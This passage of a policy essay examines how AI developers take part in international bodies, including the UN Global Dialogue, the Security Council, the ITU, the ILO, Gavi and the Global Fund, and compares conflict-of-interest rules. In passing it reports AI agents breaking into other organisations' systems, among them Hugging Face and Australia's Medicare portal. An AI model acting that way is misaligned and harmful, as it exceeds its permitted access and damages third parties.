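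The US government opposes global rules on AI, and the White House accord is a pledge by American companies to an American president. A Chinese developer could hardly sign it, and Anthropic or OpenAI might be just as reluctant to make a safety pledge to Beijing. Chinese and American developers could make the same pledge to an international organisation, as Microsoft and Baidu have done in the Compact, provided that neither government objected.

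## How AI companies take part in UN meetings without a vote

Companies can speak at many UN meetings but cannot vote. The main ways for an AI developer to take part are to register for a conference, work through a business association, or accept an invitation from the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security.

| Route | Who admits the company | What it can do | Who writes the outcome |
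|---|---|---|---|
| Registration for a conference | The UN offices that run it, under rules that states set | Attend, send written views and sometimes speak | The chairs, or governments if they negotiate a text |
| Association with consultative status | The UN Economic and Social Council, advised by a committee of 19 states | Attend, submit statements and sometimes speak, through the association | The Council's member states |
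| Invitation under rule 39 | The Security Council, usually on its president's proposal | Brief the members | The Council's members, if they agree on anything |

Consultative status comes from Article 71 of the UN Charter, which lets the Economic and Social Council consult non-governmental organisations. This status is meant for non-profit bodies, so a company cannot hold it but an association of companies can. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses worldwide, has had it since 1946. It is in the highest category, whose members can propose items for the Council's agenda. The drawback for an AI developer is that an association's position must also be acceptable to its other members, most of which buy AI or have little to do with it.

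Rule 39 of the Security Council's provisional rules of procedure allows the Council to invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. The state that holds the presidency, which changes every month, usually chooses the topic and proposes the speakers. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the UN's transcript of a debate on AI, the president proposes the guests, hears no objection and declares the matter decided. If a member objected, the invitation would need nine votes, and no permanent member could veto it. The rule is not specifically for companies, and the UN record of the same debate lists António Costa, President of the European Council, as speaking under it.

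### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the broadest of these meetings, but it has no power to make rules. Governments promised it in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set it up in 2025 through resolution 79/325. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the Dialogue is meant to exchange best practices, share experience and build common approaches.

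Companies could register without going through an association. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants from outside government needed accreditation, registration closed on 25 June, and nobody could attend purely as a private individual. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn governments about the company's models would have had to attend on behalf of an organisation.

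The programme reserved two of the main plenary debate's three parts, totalling three and a half hours, for governments. Everyone else shared the other part, which lasted one hour. The four thematic discussions had more room for non-government participants, but they ran two at a time, so a single delegate could not attend both the safety and human rights discussions.

During six months of consultations before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first. The difference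 is understandable, since most governments have no frontier developer at home and many worry about being left without the technology.

The agenda was closer to the governments' order of priorities. It began with AI's opportunities and the gap between countries, and took up safety on the second day. The one point of agreement in the consultations was that the process should continue after July, as requested in more than 500 submissions.

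### What business asked for

The ICC coordinated a joint statement from businesses for the Dialogue. ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) asks governments to invest in energy, networks and data centres; improve access to data and computing power; train people; support local innovation; keep their rules compatible; advance trust and safety; and work more closely with companies.

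The statement is closer to the governments' priorities than to those of most other groups. Its safety passage calls on governments, businesses and experts to align their testing methods, disclosure practices and ways for users to obtain redress. It proposes no limit on what a developer may build or release. It also calls for liability to be shared among everyone who builds or uses an AI system, according to each one's role and ability to reduce the risk. This could be fair to a developer whose customer misuses a model, but it could also leave a hospital or small business paying for faults it had no way to find.

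The published statement lists no signatories, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer supported it. It is also unclear which frontier developers attended the Dialogue. The ITU says technology companies took part but does not name them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) names many AI executives at other meetings that summer, but none as a speaker at the Dialogue.

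In June, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral were among the guests at the G7 summit in France, where leaders met technology executives over a working lunch. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, a new ITU commission held its first meeting, also in Geneva. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Senior executives may prefer smaller meetings with presidents and prime ministers. If so, countries that have no other access to these executives will find it harder to get answers from them at a forum open to every country.

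### Attendance and the co-chairs' summary

Sources differ on attendance at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues refer to all 193 UN member states, the number entitled to take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 organisations, including universities, campaign groups and international bodies as well as companies. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, the figures the co-chairs discussed immediately after the event. These lower figures may be an early count, or may leave out people who took part in other ways, such as online.

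The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of the discussions. According to CADE, the summary records "emerging areas of convergence", including the need to close gaps between countries, protect children and human rights, and cooperate internationally.

A co-chairs' summary is not binding. Governments did not negotiate it line by line or vote on it, so a government that disagrees with a passage can say it reflects only the co-chairs' view of the debate. The summary carries less weight than most soft law because it reports what people said and does not commit anyone to anything. It can still matter later, since diplomats often look for wording in earlier documents when they start drafting. The next session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

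Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, credit the Dialogue for holding open consultations and asking participants what the meeting should be for. But they argue that speakers discussed harms without saying who was responsible for them, and paid little attention to the role of frontier developers. They also point out that the UN has no legal authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from harms researchers have already documented, and to use those harms to set clear expectations of companies, such as mandatory disclosures.

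Critics are right that the Dialogue lacks authority, but governments never intended it to have any. Their criticism about responsibility is more useful, because the co-chairs could act on it without a new mandate. For example, the co-chairs could send each frontier developer written questions and publish the replies, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre does with complaints against companies.

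Aneja and Gupta also describe the United States as absent or on the margins, though Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The United States, home to most leading developers, took part only at working level in a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended.

### Chief executives at the Security Council

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for 23 September. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains that France did so because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot adds that it would be naive to assume governments know about every incident.

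A rule 39 invitation does not oblige anyone to come, although Barrot writes of summoning the chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, spoke by video.

France was the first to invite a group of technology chief executives to a UN Security Council meeting, but individual company staff had spoken there before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 (transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*). Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a speaker at a meeting the United States called in December 2024. Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي* reports French foreign minister Barrot's broader claim that France was the first to invite major technology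 companies to a Council meeting.

The three executives asked for similar things in September 2026. According to MyJoyOnline, Altman wanted national and international standards for measuring what a model can do, assessing its risks, choosing safeguards and deciding how much human oversight it needs. Countries could then compare evidence and check compliance. He also called for "speedy incident reporting". Delangue asked for stronger standards for monitoring AI systems and disclosing incidents.

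Amodei made the most specific proposals. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he sought agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as well as common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* adds that he wanted the tests to cover misuse and loss of control.

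Governments often learn about incidents late, and these proposals would address that. But the companies had not followed their own advice. On the day Altman spoke, Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. OpenAI had waited weeks to report it. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, seven months after the company dropped its earlier promise on safeguards.

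Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies say they are locked in a race and would slow down if they could. He replied, "They can." On this view, the race results from the companies' own choices, and governments should not treat it as inevitable.

Bengio is right that no law or technical requirement forces a company to release its next model on schedule. But he seems to accept that competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone, because he told the Council not to count on companies slowing down voluntarily. He asked governments to license frontier AI, require liability insurance, and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

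Press accounts of the three executives' speeches mention no request for licences or compulsory insurance. A developer can sincerely want a common test, which would give governments more information about a model, and still resist licences, which would let governments stop the model.

No Chinese developer briefed the meeting. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, name Bengio and the three executives as the invited speakers. All three are based in the United States. China's only speaker was therefore its ambassador, Fu Cong, who called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

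### When the home state refuses

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser representing the United States, rejected new global governance structures for AI, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

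The United States already held this position before the speeches. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the same American position at the UN a year earlier, and President Trump told the General Assembly the day before the Council met that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios repeated the position in India in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

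The United States objects mainly to an international body with authority over American policy or companies, and less to cooperation between governments. Kratsios supported sharing best practices between governments. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the United States and China had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

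Other members disagreed about who should set the rules. Barrot wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. In the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's Ed Miliband backed "a single set of global principles and standards". Russia's representative said each state should decide its own controls and international dialogue should be between governments. If the Council followed that view strictly, executives would have no part in the dialogue.

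The session ended without an international agreement. Even if most members had wanted binding standards, the United States could have vetoed them. It could not have vetoed Altman's invitation, so it is much easier for a company to be invited to the Council than to obtain a binding rule from it. The General Assembly could endorse standards over American objections, but its resolutions generally do not bind states. The United States would also have to help enforce any standard that required inspectors to enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's offices.

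This makes it hard to tell whether the executives meant what they asked for. Their government had already said publicly that it would refuse, so they risked little by asking and did not have to say which intrusive tests they would accept. Their conduct elsewhere is better evidence of their sincerity. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they could agree with their competitors on common tests and publish the results without waiting for the UN. They could also lobby the US government for the standards they requested at the UN.

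Six days after the Council met, both companies signed the White House accord. The accord does not specify what auditors must test, so it provides little of the common standard that Altman and Amodei had asked for. But it shows that the American government will accept some of the same measures when companies promise them domestically, without involving an international body.

The speeches may have had more effect on other governments. Miliband argued to the Council that governments should act because the founders of the technology had themselves said that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He also said governments should hold the companies to their offer to let officials see what they are doing. On 30 October Barrot joined a video meeting, organised by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, on how to bring advanced AI under control. It is hard to say how much the executives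 contributed to this, because the summer's incidents had already given governments a strong reason to act.

### Consultation and negotiation

The Dialogue and the Council session fit a pattern that began before 2026. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examined AI initiatives at the UN, the G7, the OECD and other bodies up to mid-2025. States set the agenda, negotiated the commitments and kept responsibility for carrying them out, while companies and other outsiders took part mainly in the consultations. This agrees with Daugirdas's account of states as gatekeepers, and adds that states usually invite outsiders only to the early stages.

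The governments leading talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact held eight thematic discussions with companies, experts and others, including one on AI. They kept these separate from the negotiations between states. Once a draft existed, outsiders received updates and could exchange views on it. States can also close a process that began openly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, consulted companies and campaigners on its AI convention. It excluded observers from the most sensitive negotiations at the request of the United States, which did not want its positions to become public.

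Consultation can still shape the final text. At the OECD, an expert group that included people from industry drafted the document that governments developed into their 2019 recommendation on AI. The group's chairman steered the group towards a text the United States could accept. A company that helps write the first draft may therefore have considerable influence, if it stays within what powerful governments want.

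Natorski's evidence comes from public documents, observation of meetings and a few interviews. It is good for showing who formally decides, but less suited to detecting a company that persuades its own government before the negotiators meet. Natorski suggests further research on such indirect influence. It may be the more important route for American developers. Meta largely wrote the White House accord that the president signed, while Altman and Amodei could only make requests in New York.

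## Membership and votes for companies inside international organisations

A few international bodies let business join or vote, as well as speak. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits companies as members. The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives employers a quarter of the votes on its treaties, and two health funds, Gavi and the Global Fund, have voting seats for industry or business on their boards. Other bodies have written rules that keep companies out of their decisions.

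### How companies join the ITU

ITU describes itself as the only UN agency open to private-sector members. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). ITU divides its work into three sectors: radio, technical standards and development. A company that becomes a Sector Member can take part in everything its sector does. Associates pay less and can take part in only one study group, a committee of specialists on one subject.

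A company needs its home state's approval to join the ITU. Under the ITU's *Terms & Conditions*, the application goes to the telecoms authority of the country where the company is headquartered. Some states let their companies apply directly to the ITU's Secretary-General, who then asks the state to approve. If the state has not objected after four months, the Secretary-General sends a reminder, and if it does not respond within four more months, the ITU admits the company. If the state objects, the ITU refers the company back to its government. A state can also end a company's participation with six months' notice. The United States could therefore keep OpenAI out of the ITU, and China could do the same to DeepSeek.

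Sector Members pay at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year in each of the radio and standards sectors and usually at least 7,950 in the development sector, so a company could join all three for 71,550 francs a year. Associates in the radio and standards sectors normally pay 10,600 francs. A frontier AI developer could easily afford these fees. A company that is more than six months late with its fee loses its rights until it pays.

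It is unclear which frontier developers are ITU members. Membership would also be weak evidence that a company joined because of AI, since large technology companies have other reasons to join. Amazon, for example, is building a satellite network, which needs radio frequencies. Executives from Anthropic, Google and other companies joined an ITU commission in July 2026, but the commission is a separate body, and a place on it does not make a company an ITU member.

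### What ITU members can decide

The study groups write the ITU's technical standards, which it calls recommendations. A Sector Member can propose a new standard, submit draft text, comment on other members' drafts and supply the document's editor. Most technical standards go through a fast-track procedure. When a study group considers a draft ready, the ITU posts it for four weeks of comments, and the draft becomes a standard without a vote if nobody raises a serious objection. Associates can take part in this process up to the final decision. Universities can submit proposals but have no part in decisions.

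Standards with consequences for regulation or policy follow a slower procedure, in which only states decide. States also control the organisation itself through a conference every four years, where they set its strategy and budget and elect its leaders. In Doha in November 2026, they re-elected the Secretary-General with 164 of 173 votes. They also chose the 48 states for the Council, which governs the ITU between conferences, as Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) reports. Companies were among the 3,000 delegates, but it was the 179 participating states that agreed on the ITU's priorities for AI. According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), these include secure and compatible AI systems, support for international standards, and help for developing countries to build skills.

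An AI developer could already use the ITU to propose a common way for AI agents to identify themselves to the computer systems they contact. Such a standard would have helped Australia work out whose agent had entered its Medicare portal, if the agent had followed it. But ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. A rule on when a developer may release a model would clearly affect regulation, so states would decide it alone. Companies therefore have more influence over technical formats than over limits on their own conduct.

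Editors and regular participants can still shape a standard long before anyone formally approves it, and few critics of the companies take part. ECNL (2025), a European group that works on the law affecting civil society, points out that campaign groups also need some form of membership to participate formally in study groups. It calls the fees "very high – if not prohibitive". A small digital rights group faces the same minimum fee as Google. The ITU can exempt international and regional organisations, especially non-profit ones, but they have to apply and meet its conditions.

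### How employers vote in the ILO

The ILO has 187 member states, and each can send four voting delegates to its yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Under the ILO's constitution, every delegate votes individually, so an employer delegate can vote against their own country's government. If a country names an employer delegate but no worker delegate, or the reverse, that delegate may speak but not vote.

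Individual companies have no vote. Governments must choose the employer delegate in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations. Indonesia's delegation, for instance, included its national employers' association, APINDO, when talks on platform work began in 2025 (The Jakarta Post, 2025). A company such as Uber can join an association and try to influence its position. One of its lawyers could also attend as an adviser to the employer delegate, but advisers can vote only when standing in for the delegate.

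The conference adopts conventions, the ILO's form of treaty, by two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 187 countries sent full delegations and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes:

- governments would have 374;
- employers would have 187;
- workers would have 187.

A convention would need 499 votes to pass. Governments and workers together would have 561, so they could pass a convention that every employer opposed. The employers would need 63 votes from the other groups to block a convention.

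Delegates cast fewer votes at real conferences, because some are absent and others abstain. In June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention 193, the first treaty on work arranged through digital platforms such as delivery apps. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the total was 414 and the convention needed 276 for a two-thirds majority.

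Abstentions matter because a second rule voids any vote in which fewer than half the delegates attending cast a vote. *A lost opportunity* (2005), by ICSF, which supports small-scale fishers, describes how employers used this rule in 2005 to stop a convention on work in fishing. It reports that employer delegates from rich and poor countries abstained, along with many Asian governments and those of the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Two years later the conference voted again and adopted a fishing convention. Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* (2007) reports the voting figures.

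| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Votes cast | Needed for a valid vote | Two-thirds of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, 2005 | 288 | 8 | Not given | 296 | 297 | 198 | Void |
| Fishing, 2007 | 437 | 2 | 22 | 439 | 296 | 293 | Adopted |
| Platform work, 2026 | 406 | 8 | 36 | 414 | Reached | 276 | Adopted |

In 2005 the employers achieved more by abstaining than they could have by voting no. One more vote against would have brought the total to the required 297, and the convention would have passed by 288 to 9.

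Employers do not seem to have tried this in 2026. During the negotiations, their representatives and a few governments argued for more flexible rules, while workers and most governments wanted stronger ones. The employers did not get their way on whether there would be a treaty, but they got some of what they wanted in its content. Afterwards, The Nation reports, the secretary-general of the International Organisation of Employers, which represents employers' associations worldwide, welcomed that each country could decide under its own law who counts as an employee.

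Convention 193 already applies to some of the AI industry's work because it covers people who label data or moderate content through online platforms. Companies must tell these workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. If a platform suspends a worker's account, the worker can ask for a written explanation and a review with human involvement.

Convention 193 will bind only the countries that ratify it. Every ILO member must put a new convention before its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year and at most within 18 months, but it does not have to ratify it. The United States voted against Convention 193, and its representative told delegates that it did not support a prescriptive, binding convention in fast-changing parts of the economy, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

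### Industry seats at Gavi and the Global Fund

Gavi's board is the clearest example of an international body in which industry representatives vote on how to spend money. It has 27 voting members, plus a chief executive who does not vote. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025), a chapter in a book on international organisations, gives the distribution:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
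| Independent individuals | 9 |
| Donor governments | 5 |
| Governments of countries that receive vaccines | 5 |
| UNICEF, the World Bank and the WHO | 3 |
| Vaccine manufacturers | 2 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| Civil society organisations | 1 |
| Research and technical institutes | 1 |

One manufacturers' seat belongs to companies from industrialised countries and the other to companies from developing countries. Trade associations fill both seats, but the people who hold them often work for a particular manufacturer. In late 2025 an executive director of the Indian vaccine maker Bharat Biotech held the developing-country seat, according to Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2025).

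Gavi's board needs 14 members present to take decisions, so the two manufacturers on it cannot pass or block a decision on their own at a meeting. Either can block a decision made in writing without a meeting, because Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020) then require every voting member to agree. The procedures also let the board remove a member, for example for fraud, by a three-fourths vote of the others. But the group that chose the removed member picks the replacement, so the board can remove a manufacturer's representative without taking away the industry's seat.

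Gavi buys vaccines, so the vaccine manufacturers on its board have a conflict of interest. In 2011 the board made them leave before it discussed paying for vaccines against additional diseases. The manufacturers considered this too harsh. They said they could have given the board useful information, such as how long it takes to start producing a vaccine. They also said other members had something to gain, since countries on the board might receive the vaccines and UN agencies might receive money to deliver them.

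Gavi came to accept part of this argument. Any member whose organisation might receive money from a decision may now stay, make a statement and answer questions, but may not vote, and the minutes record this. Members must disclose their interests every year and when new ones arise. For example, one independent member declared that a stepdaughter worked for Pfizer.

Even under this arrangement, manufacturers do not sit on some committees that handle sensitive decisions. They gave up their place on Gavi's executive committee in 2012, which the board's chair said would simplify decision making, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI “strengthens governance structure”* (2012). Minutes from Gavi (2025) show that the fourteen people the board named to its committee on market-sensitive decisions in December 2025 included no manufacturer. However, the alternate member for the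 industrialised-country manufacturers was given a place on the governance committee, which vets candidates for the board.

The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives one of its 20 voting board seats to business and another to private foundations. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present in each of two groups of ten. One group is made up of donor governments, business and foundations, and the other of developing countries and non-governmental organisations. With everyone present, four members of either group can block a decision, so business would need three allies among the donors and foundations to do so. The Global Fund requires board members to disclose conflicts of interest and can keep them out of decisions that affect them.

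Both funds are foundations under Swiss law, so no treaty had to define who could hold votes, which made it easier to give them to companies. But neither fund can impose duties on a state or a company that has not agreed to them, so their power comes from their money. Money also affects governance at Gavi, where donors divide their five board seats according to what they pledge. The United States lost its seat after failing to pledge, as Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* reports.

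### Rules that keep companies at a distance

The WHO has a vote on Gavi's board but gives companies no vote in its own assembly. Its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which member states adopted in 2016, covers companies, non-governmental organisations, foundations and academic institutions. Before working with one of these bodies, WHO staff must check its background and interests and weigh the risks to the WHO's independence. They must also publish basic information about the body in a register. Business associations can gain the right to attend meetings and speak. The WHO does not work with the tobacco or arms industries.

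Under the framework, the WHO also treats a charity or research group as a company if companies have enough influence over it. An AI body would need a similar rule, because developers fund research institutes, and an institute that depended on their money could otherwise take a seat meant for independent scientists.

Developing countries pushed hardest for the framework. Daugirdas quotes a supporter who saw it as a chance to "reclaim international health governance" from companies and foundations, and who accused rich countries of often resisting strong safeguards. The Indian legal scholar B.S. Chimni had argued in 2004 that the more that companies take part in the UN, the harder it becomes for poorer countries to use the UN to restrain companies.

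The rules on tobacco are much stricter. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. They recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and do so openly. They also advise governments to refuse gifts and partnerships from the industry, and not to accept an industry-drafted voluntary code as a substitute for law.

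The assumption behind these rules fits AI poorly. Tobacco kills people who use it as its makers intend, and governments want them to stop using it. Most governments want their citizens to use more AI, and a developer can share a government's interest in preventing a disaster. But the recommendation on voluntary codes could apply to AI without that assumption. A government that followed it could still have welcomed the White House accord, which Meta largely wrote, but could not have used the accord as a reason to delay legislation.

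The UN's guidelines on cooperation with business, first issued in 2000 and revised in 2015, are the most permissive of these texts. They encourage partnerships between UN bodies and companies as long as the UN keeps its independence, gives no company an unfair advantage and does not endorse products. They exclude much the same companies as the Global Compact, and any complicit in human rights abuses. A UN agency could therefore probably work with any frontier developer, but it would have to be open about the arrangement and careful with the UN's name.

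### The case for the developers' knowledge

Supporters of a role for industry argue that outsiders cannot write good rules for products they do not understand. Gavi's history gives them some evidence. In its first ten years, Gavi combined the orders of many countries but otherwise relied mostly on the market, and prices fell less than it had hoped. The vaccine industry and others told Gavi that it could have done much more. Gavi then adopted a more active strategy, which included paying for some vaccines in advance and guaranteeing how much it would buy. In 2012, new agreements cut the price of rotavirus vaccines by two-thirds. A year later, an Indian company agreed to sell a vaccine against five diseases for $1.19 a dose, compared with an earlier average of $2.17.

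The industry's advice helped to lower its own prices, contrary to what a simple theory of corporate influence would predict. But manufacturers also gained from the new strategy, because they were paid earlier and knew how much they would sell. They were also competing for the orders, so a company that withheld information or asked too high a price could lose business to a rival. AI developers compete just as hard, but most of them would save money if an international body demanded less testing.

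Capture happens when an industry bends the rules meant for it towards its own interests. In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) argues that this has already happened in AI, where the most influential companies shape both the law and the wider debate to protect their business and draw attention away from people their practices harm. They can also do this across borders, and national law is an incomplete defence because a company can avoid one country's strict rules by developing or testing harmful products in another. Arun therefore wants governments to build common international rules in the public interest, and on this view an international body is worth having only if the companies do not control it.

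A regulator can obtain a company's knowledge without giving it a vote, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Two existing approaches do this without losing much information. Gavi's manufacturers explain production times to the board and then take no part in the decision. The tobacco guidelines go further, recommending that governments require companies to report on their production, marketing and lobbying but keep them out of policymaking.

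Developers could object that they will be less frank with a body that excludes them from decisions, which is a real drawback if disclosure is voluntary. But a vote would not guarantee frankness, because a developer with a board seat could still leave out unflattering examples, as Anthropic did from its public risk report. A legal duty to disclose, with outsiders who can check the disclosures, would address the problem more directly.

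### Votes for a dozen developers

An AI organisation modelled on the ILO would have difficulty if it asked each country to name an industry delegate, because every country has employers but very few have a frontier developer. Developers might influence the choice of delegate in the United States, China, France and perhaps a few others. In the remaining 180 or so countries, the most representative companies would be businesses that buy AI or build products on it. A bank in Kenya or a hospital group in Brazil might want cheap access to models but also want developers to bear the cost when a model fails.

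Representing developers through national associations could be an advantage. An association with many kinds of member is harder for a single developer to control, and a vote spread over 187 countries would not give a dozen companies power over rules meant for them. But this arrangement would do little to bring in the developers' knowledge, which was the main reason for including industry. Developers would probably attend as advisers, as company lawyers can in the ILO.

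Industry seats like those at Gavi would involve developers directly, but with so few seats, each would be a large privilege. If an AI board had two industry seats with three-year terms and twelve developers took turns, each company would serve for three years in every eighteen, and a competitor would speak for it during the other fifteen. Developers would be reluctant to give a competitor their unpublished test results, and competition law might forbid it. Gavi splits its industry seats between richer and poorer countries. An AI board would probably have one American seat and one Chinese seat, and both governments would take a close interest in who filled them.

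Gavi's conflict-of-interest rule would work less well in an AI body. Many of Gavi's decisions, such as choosing auditors or organising its staff, have no direct effect on vaccine makers' income, so the manufacturers can vote on them. A body that set safety rules for frontier models would make few such decisions, because nearly every rule would change some developer's costs, delay its releases or affect its rivals. Developers would therefore hardly ever vote unless the board failed to apply the rule honestly, in which case they would be voting on their own obligations.

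Giving developers a vote makes more sense in a body that spends money than in one that writes rules. Governments might create a fund, with a board like Gavi's, to give poorer countries access to computing power and AI models. Developers could advise it on prices and on which models a country's hospitals could run. They would have to recuse themselves from decisions about which company's services to buy, but they could vote on many other matters. A separate body would continue to write safety rules.

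### Who would take the workers' place

Employers' votes are tolerable in the ILO partly because workers have the same number. Workers are well suited to counterbalancing employers. Their unions have members who pay dues and elect leaders, so a government can work out which union is the most representative. Workers also deal with employers every day, often know when a company is not telling the truth, and have a clear interest in the result.

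No group plays this part for AI, although several could play some of it:

- **Trade unions** are already organised in most countries and care about monitoring, dismissal by software and lost jobs. They have less reason to give priority to biological weapons or a break-in at a government server.
- **Consumer and digital rights groups** speak for people who use AI or suffer from its mistakes, but few have many members, and most lack the staff to question a developer about its tests.
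- **Independent scientists and evaluators** can judge technical claims. They represent nobody in particular, and many rely on developers for access, money or their next job.
- **Developers' own employees** know most about what happens inside the companies, including incidents like the German wiki takeover. But staff who own shares gain when the company does, and speaking out can end a career.

A board could combine these groups, as Gavi does in a small way with its separate seats for civil society and research institutes. An AI board with two industry seats might also have two for scientists who take no money from developers and two for unions and rights groups. Each group would need a fair way to choose its representatives, who would have a duty to report back. The Global Fund's delegation of non-governmental organisations from developing countries reports back, for example, by publishing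 *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) for groups that had not attended.

Governments from poorer countries may not accept seats for campaign groups as a counterweight to developers. Daugirdas describes their complaint in the early 2000s that some campaign groups, especially those from rich countries, had a stronger voice at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund than many small developing states. If most of the groups on an AI board had their offices in London, Brussels or San Francisco, the complaint would be justified again. Reserving some seats for groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America would help, but only if the board also paid for their travel, technical staff and time. Developers can assign a team to every meeting, and the ITU's experience with fees suggests that groups gain little from a right to participate if they cannot afford to use it.

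## Associations that certify or audit their member companies

An international body can let companies help write its rules without trusting them to follow those rules. Private security companies, internet companies and American stockbrokers have associations in which members accept a code and someone else checks whether they follow it.

A board, usually made up of company representatives and outsiders, admits members and can expel them. Auditors compare each company's practice with the association's code, whereas the UN Global Compact relies on companies to report on themselves. People who believe a member has harmed them can complain to the association. But an association also needs someone outside it, such as a large customer or a regulator, to make membership worth having. Otherwise a company that expects a bad audit loses little by leaving.

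### From a document for states to a code for companies

In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. Iraq could not prosecute them, because an order from the American-led occupation had given foreign contractors immunity.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross were already leading talks on such companies. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq, endorsed the resulting Montreux Document. The document is not itself legally binding. Its first part contains 27 statements of what international law already requires, and its second lists 73 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it. It deals separately with states that hire security companies, states where the companies operate and states where they are based.

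Governments could endorse the first part without accepting new duties, because it restates existing law. A similar document for AI would have less law to restate, since no general rule of international law covers how developers test or release models. It could still explain how existing duties apply, for instance that a state should take reasonable steps to stop companies on its territory from breaking into another country's computer systems.

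Two years later, in November 2010, 58 security companies signed their own text in Geneva, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The code allows guards to use deadly force only against a grave threat to life. It bans torture and human trafficking, and requires companies to vet and train their staff, control their weapons and record incidents. About 700 companies had signed by 2013.

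Signing the code placed little burden on a company while nobody checked compliance. In September 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups set up the International Code of Conduct Association, which charges fees and monitors its members. It began with 135 companies, about a fifth of the number that had signed the code. Some of the other signatories may have closed or stopped working abroad, so the difference may overstate how many were avoiding oversight. Even so, the number of developers that signed an AI code would be a poor guide to how many would accept an auditor.

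### How the security association checks its members

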